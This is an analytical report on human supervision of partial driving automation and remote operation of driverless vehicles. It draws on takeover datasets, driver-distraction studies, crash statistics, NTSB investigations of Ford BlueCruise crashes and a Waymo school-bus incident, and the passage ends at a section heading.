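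In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) present ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover has a 20-second clip, centred on the moment of disengagement, that combines video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedal use and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The drivers were not a random sample. All the recordings come from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that either controlled the car or logged data while the manufacturer's system controlled it. The researchers made some recordings around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers from the openpilot community shared the rest. People who install such software are probably more interested in the technology than the average owner, and may know its limits better. Some drivers also contributed many more clips than others.

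In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips and unclear cases, then analysed the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or followed another vehicle. When they relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time, so the sample may still include some planned manoeuvres.

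In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. Pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off, and the median gap between action and disengagement was only 0.08 seconds, so acting first does not show that these drivers foresaw trouble. The system usually issued no request from which to measure a takeover time, so the result is hard to compare with those from simulators.

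Wang and Zhou also calculated the time to collision by dividing the gap to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed. A car that is 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the driver brakes gently and the closing speed falls to 8 m/s over the next second, the gap shrinks to 21 metres and the time to collision still falls, to about 2.6 seconds. If the driver brakes harder and the closing speed falls to 5 m/s in that second, the gap shrinks to 22.5 metres and the time to collision rises to 4.5 seconds.

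In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the 2,031 conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

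The study shows that danger often peaks after the driver has taken control, so a crash count that stopped at disengagement would miss some conflicts that began under automation. This does not mean that taking over put these drivers in more danger. Time to collision keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough, so its lowest point is likely to come after disengagement in any car still closing on the traffic ahead at that moment. The study did not compare these drivers with people who drove manually towards slower traffic, and it cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

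The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more critical takeovers. In 43% of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of these rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the logged data. The car's own system may have tracked that vehicle correctly, because the logs do not include everything the system detects.

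Drivers seem to take over when the car brakes less than a person would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the moments before they took over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted, but adding this information improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

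ADAS-TO contains only takeovers and leaves out cases where the driver should have taken over but did not, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of machine errors that people miss. Its videos were filmed facing the road, so they do not show where drivers were looking.

### Distraction over four weeks

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IIHS have filmed drivers inside the car. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 volunteers near Boston each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups by software version.

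The table shows how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent on tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group and period | Manual driving | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
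| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were careful with Pilot Assist at first and more distracted later, which fits the theory that people check a machine less as they see it work. But the data cover very little driving, as the last column shows. The 24.7% for group B is about nine minutes of activity in total across ten people, so one driver eating for several minutes could account for much of it.

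IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups did such tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but groups A and B did so only in the second half of the month. Weighted by hours over the whole month, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual driving time on these tasks, and group B spent about 11% and 12%.

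Group C provides more data and a clearer difference, but it also differed from the other groups in other ways. For this group, the researchers recruited people who drove more on motorways and emphasised the system's benefits in training. Drivers in every group also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they chose easy stretches of road, they might have eaten or used a phone there even without the system.

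Hands-off driving varied even more. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier analysis of group A, which found that drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Drivers in group B almost never did so.

### Learning how to satisfy a reminder

Level 2 cars issue attention reminders to keep drivers from drifting away from the task. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people who were new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver turned the wheel slightly. If it detected no input, it escalated in stages:

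1. The screen showed a steering-wheel icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light.
2. The light flashed faster and the car sounded a tone, then two.
3. The car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, reminders that ended at the first stage rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. An engineer who saw only the escalations might conclude that drivers had become much more attentive.

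In the video, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel around first-stage reminders was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also looked away from the road and did other tasks more. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the car before the warnings became unpleasant.

The reminders also tested attention poorly. In 52% of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was presumably not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers stopped 126 reminders with a knee or another part of the body. Drivers who are often reminded to hold the wheel when they are already holding it may come to treat the reminder as a chore.

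Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline may mostly show how one person learned. The researchers coded behaviour only around reminders, so they cannot say how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. In about a third of the first-stage cases, they could not code where the driver was looking, for example because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses.

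It is uncertain how safety changes when drivers learn the timing of attention reminders. IIHS notes that longer lapses of attention carry a higher risk of a crash, but short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. A camera that tracks gaze would stop drivers from avoiding reminders by steadying the wheel with a knee, though they might learn the timing of the camera-based reminders too. A one-hour test of a reminder system would be too short to show this learning, so testers need to follow drivers for weeks.

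AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* reports a similar pattern with longer use of other systems. In a study by the American motoring organisation AAA, attention warnings increased over six to eight weeks. Drivers were less likely to use the systems in heavy traffic or bad weather, which suggests they still had some sense of the systems' limits.

### What drivers say about misuse and takeovers

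Interviews can help explain why drivers make the choices recorded on camera. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system that also works away from motorways. Drivers said they switched the automation off when they expected it to fail, for instance in bad weather or on an unusual road, and after it steered erratically or ran a red light.

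Other reasons were social. Drivers took over because a passenger felt uneasy, because they feared angering other road users, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them. In a disengagement log, a takeover to calm a passenger can look the same as one to prevent a crash.

In a companion paper, the researchers reported that users might drive without hands or attention, move the wheel to fake attentiveness, or sleep with the system on. These accounts are fairly good evidence that such behavior happens, because drivers have little to gain by inventing it, but they cannot show how often it happens. The researchers recruited through online forums, and 91% of participants were men and 30% were engineers. The study lists reasons for disengaging that came up at least five times, which excludes one-off stories but does not give a rate for Tesla drivers in general.

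People also cannot report a lapse they never noticed. Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had expected the car to act, and interviewing them the day before would probably not have revealed this problem.

Surveys reach more people but have some of the same weaknesses. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports on an IIHS survey that asked owners whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Among owners of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The systems may encourage different attitudes or attract different buyers.

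The same doubt applies to another IIHS survey, described in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Drivers reported staying more engaged if their system let them make small steering corrections without switching it off. To find out whether the design causes this, researchers could randomly assign drivers to two versions of the same car.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

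A distracted driver may still crash less often if the automation prevents more crashes than the distraction causes. Researchers cannot determine whether this happens by observing drivers, so they use crash records.

Some of the largest reported safety benefits come from features other than partial automation. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700,000 crashes of General Motors vehicles, in which injury crashes were 57% lower with automatic emergency braking and 14% lower with lane keep assist. Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026) reports that the fullest package of features cut property damage claims by 39%, compared with 13% for the most basic package. The fullest package included adaptive cruise control but not continuous steering, so the result does not show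 what happens when a driver supervises a car that steers itself.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reviews insurance studies that estimate the effect of each feature separately. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims, but adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. BMW's partial automation also added nothing to the benefit of its other systems. IIHS points out that the claims data do not show the type of road or whether the system was on. Many minor low-speed crashes could therefore hide a benefit on motorways.

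To look for a safety benefit from partial automation, Cicchino used police reports from 17 US states and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways. According to Automotive Fleet, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had a 62% lower rate of front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance system. But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was the same on low-speed roads, where drivers would seldom have used it. Something else, such as better headlights or more careful buyers, must explain much of the difference. BMW's system showed no significant benefit over lane departure prevention alone.

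Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but this does not show that it has no effect. The records show which cars had the system but not how much drivers used it, and the three Volvo groups used Pilot Assist for only 7% to 35% of their motorway hours. If a system cut crashes by 20% while it was on, and drivers used it for 10% of their distance, total crashes would fall by only 2%. Few studies could detect a change that small, whether it was a benefit or a harm.

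The president of IIHS said in July 2026 that these systems can have a benefit, but also worried that they enable distraction, according to WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026).

### Tesla's safety figures

Manufacturers can avoid one of these problems because they can record when a system is on. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), the current name of its Level 2 system, and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the first figure comes from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. With that many collisions, chance cannot explain the eightfold difference, but the comparison may still be unfair.

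Road type is one reason. Cicchino notes that US interstates carried 26% of miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. A system used only on interstates would therefore go 2.6 times as far between crashes as the average car, even if it had no effect on safety. Cicchino also cites Goodall, who adjusted earlier Tesla figures for highway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The objection is weaker for FSD because it also drives on city streets, and Tesla claims five times fewer collisions off the highway as well.

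Teslas are also newer than the average US car and have emergency braking, and their owners probably differ from other drivers in age and income. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas removes the difference between cars, but drivers still choose when to use FSD and may take over when the road becomes difficult. If they do, the manual miles would be harder than the FSD miles.

According to The Next Web, Tesla also reports its collision figure itself, using a different counting method from the US regulator's. If a company assigned crashes just after disengagement to the human driver, automation would look safer and manual driving more dangerous. The ADAS-TO results suggest that this short period deserves particular care.

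In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argues that the safety claims are too flawed to support any useful conclusion. Some benefit might remain after correcting for the flaws, but outsiders would need crash and mileage data broken down by road, driver and age of car to find out.

Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents evidence for a European exemption, reports that the company's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. By the classical calculation used earlier for test fleets, this shows with 95% confidence only that such collisions occur less than once per 265,000 miles. The true rate could therefore be worse than the one Tesla gives for the average US driver. An engineering fleet's record is also weak evidence of how customers behave after months of use.

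A fairer trial would switch the system on and off at random for the same owners, in alternating months, and compare all their crashes. The comparison would count crashes that follow a takeover and reflect any change in how owners drive without the system. At one major collision per 5.3 million miles, researchers would need about 530 million miles of FSD driving to observe 100, so only a manufacturer with a very large fleet could run the trial.

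## Crash investigations of partial automation

A crash investigation can sometimes show what a driver was doing in the last seconds before an impact, which crash rates cannot, if the car kept a record. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at over 70 mph. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died.

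### San Antonio: six glances in five seconds

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford to Houston, following directions shown on its centre screen to a charging station. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk, but the NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped.

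The camera system logged the Ford driver's gaze five times a second. The table shows the last five seconds, with rounded distances.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Duration | Distance | Alert timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 47 m | at least 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 53 m | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 0 |
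| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 33 m | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 0 |

The car travelled about 167 metres in this time, and the driver was looking at the road for only 33 of them. He received no alert because of how the timer worked:

1. The timer starts when the driver's eyes leave the road.
2. If it reaches 5 seconds, the car issues a warning, which escalates if the driver still does not look up.
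3. If the camera detects the driver's eyes on the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer returns to zero.
4. The next glance away starts a new 5-second count.

Each brief look at the road therefore cancelled the count. The system classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. In principle, a driver could look at the screen for 4.8 of every 5 seconds without triggering an alert.

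A driver-monitoring camera can register a glance that lasts a fifth of a second, but a person needs longer to recognise a stopped car they do not expect. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly saw road scenes. When 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

The driver had received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second, he was about 270 metres from the Honda, on a straight, lit road with a clear view. Stopping from that speed takes about 70 metres of hard braking, plus 33 metres for each second before he brakes, so the alert came early enough for him to stop. He presumably looked up, because the warning did not escalate, but he was soon looking at the screen again.

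A shorter time limit alone might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the system would still have counted a glance as attention. The NTSB wants monitoring systems to add up short glances over a longer period, as a European test protocol already does. Even with such a system, whether the driver got another warning in the last five seconds would have depended on how long he looked at the road after the second alert, which the car did not record.

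Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake suddenly. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, and the car was travelling at 74.7 mph. Emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions, which in effect left the driver as the only safeguard.

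### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving with BlueCruise at 72 mph through a motorway work zone with a 45 mph limit when her car hit a stationary Hyundai. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota. The crash killed both of those drivers, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

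Alcohol, speed and probably a phone played a part. The NTSB estimates the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, based on a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash. That is about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Cannabis may have added to the effect. The curve of the road limited her view to about 160 metres, a distance that takes 5 seconds to cover at her speed but nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit.

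According to the camera system, the driver looked at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But the one image it saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at the time. Investigators could not examine the phone itself, so they do not know whether she was using an app.

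Investigators tested whether the camera would have detected a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. In a parked Mach-E at a Ford site, a man sat as the driver in the crash had and looked at a phone he was holding there. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. This test of one man in a parked car shows that the flaw exists, but not how often drivers exploit it.

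The two crashes require different fixes. In San Antonio, the camera measured the driver's gaze correctly, but the timer used the measurement poorly. In Philadelphia, the measurement was probably wrong, so a better timer would not have helped. Neither fix would enable the system to detect a driver who watches the road but expects the car to brake, as many of those who crashed on the Swedish test track did.

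Ford's cars also have a speed assistant that adjusts the cruising speed to the limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The car in Philadelphia did not record whether the assistant was on. The NTSB infers that it was off, because 72 mph is more than 20 mph above the work zone limit. This assumes that the car's camera had read the roadworks signs. The stored map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, and 72 mph is less than 20 mph above that.

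### Probable causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond while distracted, likely by the navigation display, and that this distraction stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the Honda's position and the system's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the crash. For Philadelphia, it gave the probable cause as the driver's alcohol impairment and distraction, likely by a phone, with the distraction stemming from over-reliance and misuse. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

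The board made six new recommendations:

- **Ford** should make its monitoring system count repeated short glances, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible. It should also require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use and tighten the speed tolerance.
- **NHTSA** should require similar driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with crash records that show what the automation was doing and automatic crash reports to the manufacturer.
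- **The US Department of Transportation** should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what they can handle.

The NTSB (2026) wrote to all three in April, asking for replies within 90 days, but it cannot force them to act. Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise that will handle motorway interchanges and merges (Levin, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*). The driver will still have to supervise it, so better monitoring will matter at least as much.

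NHTSA has more power because it can seek a recall. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* reports that the agency's investigation covers 129,222 vehicles and has reached the stage required before a recall. NHTSA is examining drivers' ability to respond when the system reaches its limits, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation*. The agency is therefore considering human performance in deciding whether the product is defective.

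### A late request: the Xiaomi SU7

Neither Ford warned its driver of the obstacle in time to act. A Xiaomi SU7 did issue a warning before it crashed on a motorway in Anhui, China, on 29 March 2025, killing three young women. Roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. Xiaomi published this log a few days later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver-assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
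| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Hands-off-wheel alert |
| 22:44:24 | System warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers slightly right and presses the brake pedal 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits a concrete barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

The driver took over within about a second or two of the warning, faster than many participants in simulator experiments, but still crashed. The log records times only to the second, so the warning came between one and five seconds before impact. At 116 km/h, the car travelled 32 metres every second. The driver had to work out that the lane was closed, find the diversion and brake in less time than the 5 to 7 seconds that experimenters commonly allow for a takeover.

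The driver may have braked only partially because they did not yet understand what lay ahead, or because they were trying to steer around the barrier. A log of pedal positions is not enough to tell which. Xiaomi also said that the emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. As in San Antonio, the driver faced a type of obstacle that the automatic brakes were not built to handle.

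In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do or to use customers to test unapproved software. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. Honest advertising may reduce over-reliance, but this driver would have had more time only if the car had detected the roadworks earlier or approached them more slowly.

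### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about.

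Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars send the company data over the mobile network, but the data do not show whether an airbag has inflated. The Philadelphia car also placed an automatic emergency call, but the call did not indicate whether BlueCruise was on.

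According to the NTSB, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes by December 2025, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. The next highest manufacturer total was 99, and Ford had reported 35. For 83% of Tesla's reports, the company had learned of the crash from data the car sent automatically.

Automatic reporting explains part of this gap but probably not all of it. The other 17% of Tesla's reports come to about 415, still four times as many as any other manufacturer filed. Tesla drivers may use automation more, or the systems may crash more often. It is impossible to tell which from the reports without mileage figures.

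The gap can make a company with poor records look safe. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* cites Ford's figure of more than half a billion miles driven with BlueCruise and counts 32 reported crashes. That would be one crash per 16 million miles, about three times the distance Tesla claims for FSD between major collisions. But nobody knows how many BlueCruise crashes are missing from the count, and FSD also drives on city streets.

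### Similar crashes with other systems

Stationary vehicles and inattentive drivers are also a problem for systems other than Ford's. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA is investigating openpilot, the open-source software behind the ADAS-TO recordings, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. Even technically minded drivers may be at risk.

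The NTSB also found inattention stemming from over-reliance in each of its earlier Level 2 investigations, which involved Teslas. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for only 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards, according to CBT News.

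In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into the opposite error, braking for no apparent reason, which covered 695,000 Teslas. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. After software updates, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), though part of the fall could be due to owners no longer reporting incidents. The decision does not cover Tesla drivers' attention or the separate investigation of FSD.

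### What an investigation can prove

Investigators can often establish what happened and in what order. The Ford data leave little doubt about the cars' speed or the absence of braking. It is harder to prove why a driver behaved in a certain way. Recorder data cannot show whether a driver would have paid more attention with less automation, so they cannot prove that over-reliance caused a distraction.

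In San Antonio, the driver's three glances at the screen were each shorter than 2 seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a glance at a device in the car. People also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. The two alerts are better evidence of over-reliance, because each came after he had looked away for at least 5 continuous seconds. Few people would do that at 120 km/h if they were steering. He also knew the car well, having bought it new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles.

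The effect of over-reliance is harder to isolate in the Philadelphia crash, because the driver was drunk, speeding and holding a phone, and could easily have crashed without BlueCruise. The automation may have encouraged her to use the phone, or she may have done so whenever she drove.

Missing data adds to the uncertainty. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved images of the road recorded nothing. In Philadelphia, it saved only the last two seconds, so the NTSB could not tell when another car, a Hyundai Genesis, had swerved out of the lane ahead. If the Genesis was blocking the driver's view of the stationary cars, the driver had less than the calculated five seconds to see them.

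Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can also distort judgments about a crash. Someone who knows that a Honda was standing in the lane may consider a 12-second view of it ample. Investigators can compare how other drivers handled the same hazard without advance knowledge of it. In San Antonio, a woman ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time, although she described it as a narrow escape. In Philadelphia, the Genesis driver avoided the stationary cars but lost control and hit the barriers. These cases support the NTSB's view that an attentive driver could have reacted, but they also suggest that the Philadelphia hazard was difficult even for someone who saw it.

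Investigators also study crashes, not uneventful trips. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles, and many of them may have glanced at the screen as the San Antonio driver did. To find out how much such glances raise crash risk, researchers would have to compare the minutes before crashes with ordinary driving on similar roads at similar times. Ford already collects attention alerts from a random sample of its cars, which could be a starting point, but it would also need to record short glances.

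### Blaming the driver or the design

Ford told NHTSA that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. The safeguards may well have worked as designed, but that does not settle the dispute, because the timer that returned to zero after a 0.2-second glance was also working as designed.

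Ford knew from its own research that people could misunderstand partial automation. Jacobs describes an early Ford trial of General Motors' Super Cruise in which 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged. In 2019 studies of Ford's system, more than half of participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the car would correct a drift out of its lane. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it improved the displays and alerts before the launch and has seen no sign of confusion since. This research does not explain the San Antonio crash, because the NTSB found that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do.

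The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from use as evidence in civil suits for damages. Asking which change would work is also more useful for preventing crashes than assigning blame. Even when a driver is at fault, a different design might have saved a life. Ford's manual already told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, so repeating this instruction would probably achieve little. Glances at a navigation screen are also easy to predict, since Ford built the screen into the car.

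The Philadelphia driver's speed is a stronger reason to change the design than her drinking, which Ford did not cause and its camera could not detect. BlueCruise held 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and a stricter limit on the system's speed would have given both the driver and the emergency braking more time.

Ford's best defence is that a car that brakes hard for every bridge could cause crashes behind it, and its driver might switch the system off. NHTSA's finding on Tesla suggests that some unnecessary braking is less dangerous than carmakers feared, although those incidents were rare and a more sensitive system could produce many more. Failing to detect a stationary car is much more dangerous. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began emergency braking 146 feet (45 metres) from a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious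 or fatal injury in a rear-end crash was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

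## Incident records of remote operators

When a driverless vehicle gets stuck or its software cannot interpret a scene, the person who helps may be in another state or country. Little is publicly known about how well these remote operators do their work. The public record consists mostly of short incident reports and letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey, who began an inquiry in February 2026.

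The work takes two forms, which differ in what the person sees, decides and controls:

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Views from the vehicle's sensors, often with the vehicle's proposed plan | Live video from the vehicle |
| Decides | The answer to a question, or a suggested path | Speed and direction from moment to moment |
| Controls | Nothing directly, because the driving system carries out the advice or rejects it | Steering, acceleration and braking |

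In Koopman's scheme, a remote assistant is usually a decision-maker and a remote driver is an operator. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff only assist. For example, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. The seventh company, Tesla, also allows remote driving.

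The boundary is less clear at very low speeds. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The company says it has never used the tool outside training.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on an undivided road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required approaching drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next:

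1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. While it waited, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

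Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. When the investigation opened in January, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that the car relied on the agent's wrong answer. This is the most likely explanation, but the NTSB's account establishes only that the car moved after the answer.

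Software could also have contributed. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles because some of them stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software had wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The company linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident.

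Waymo's correction may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing the correction in 2,895 vehicles because most of the known violations came after Waymo said the work was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said how many of the later violations involved a remote agent.

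### What a yes-or-no question does to the task

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or why they answered "No", so any explanation is inference. One possible problem is the wording of the question, which combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the agent had answered these separately, the software could have compared each answer with its own sensor data and kept the vehicle stopped if they conflicted.

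The question also does not mention the consequence of the answer. The agent was asked to classify an object, but the answer effectively allowed a car to drive past children. People probably look more carefully when approving a manoeuvre than when labelling a picture.

The traffic may also have misled the agent. Four cars had driven past the bus before the agent answered, which would suggest that the bus's signals were off. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and a typical exchange lasts only seconds. An agent who waits for a clearer view may therefore score worse than one who answers at once.

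Because a wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car for perhaps a minute, the car should need stronger evidence to go than to wait. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "no" about a school bus. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. In practice the benefit would be smaller because both would be looking at the same images.

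### Two Tesla crashes under remote control

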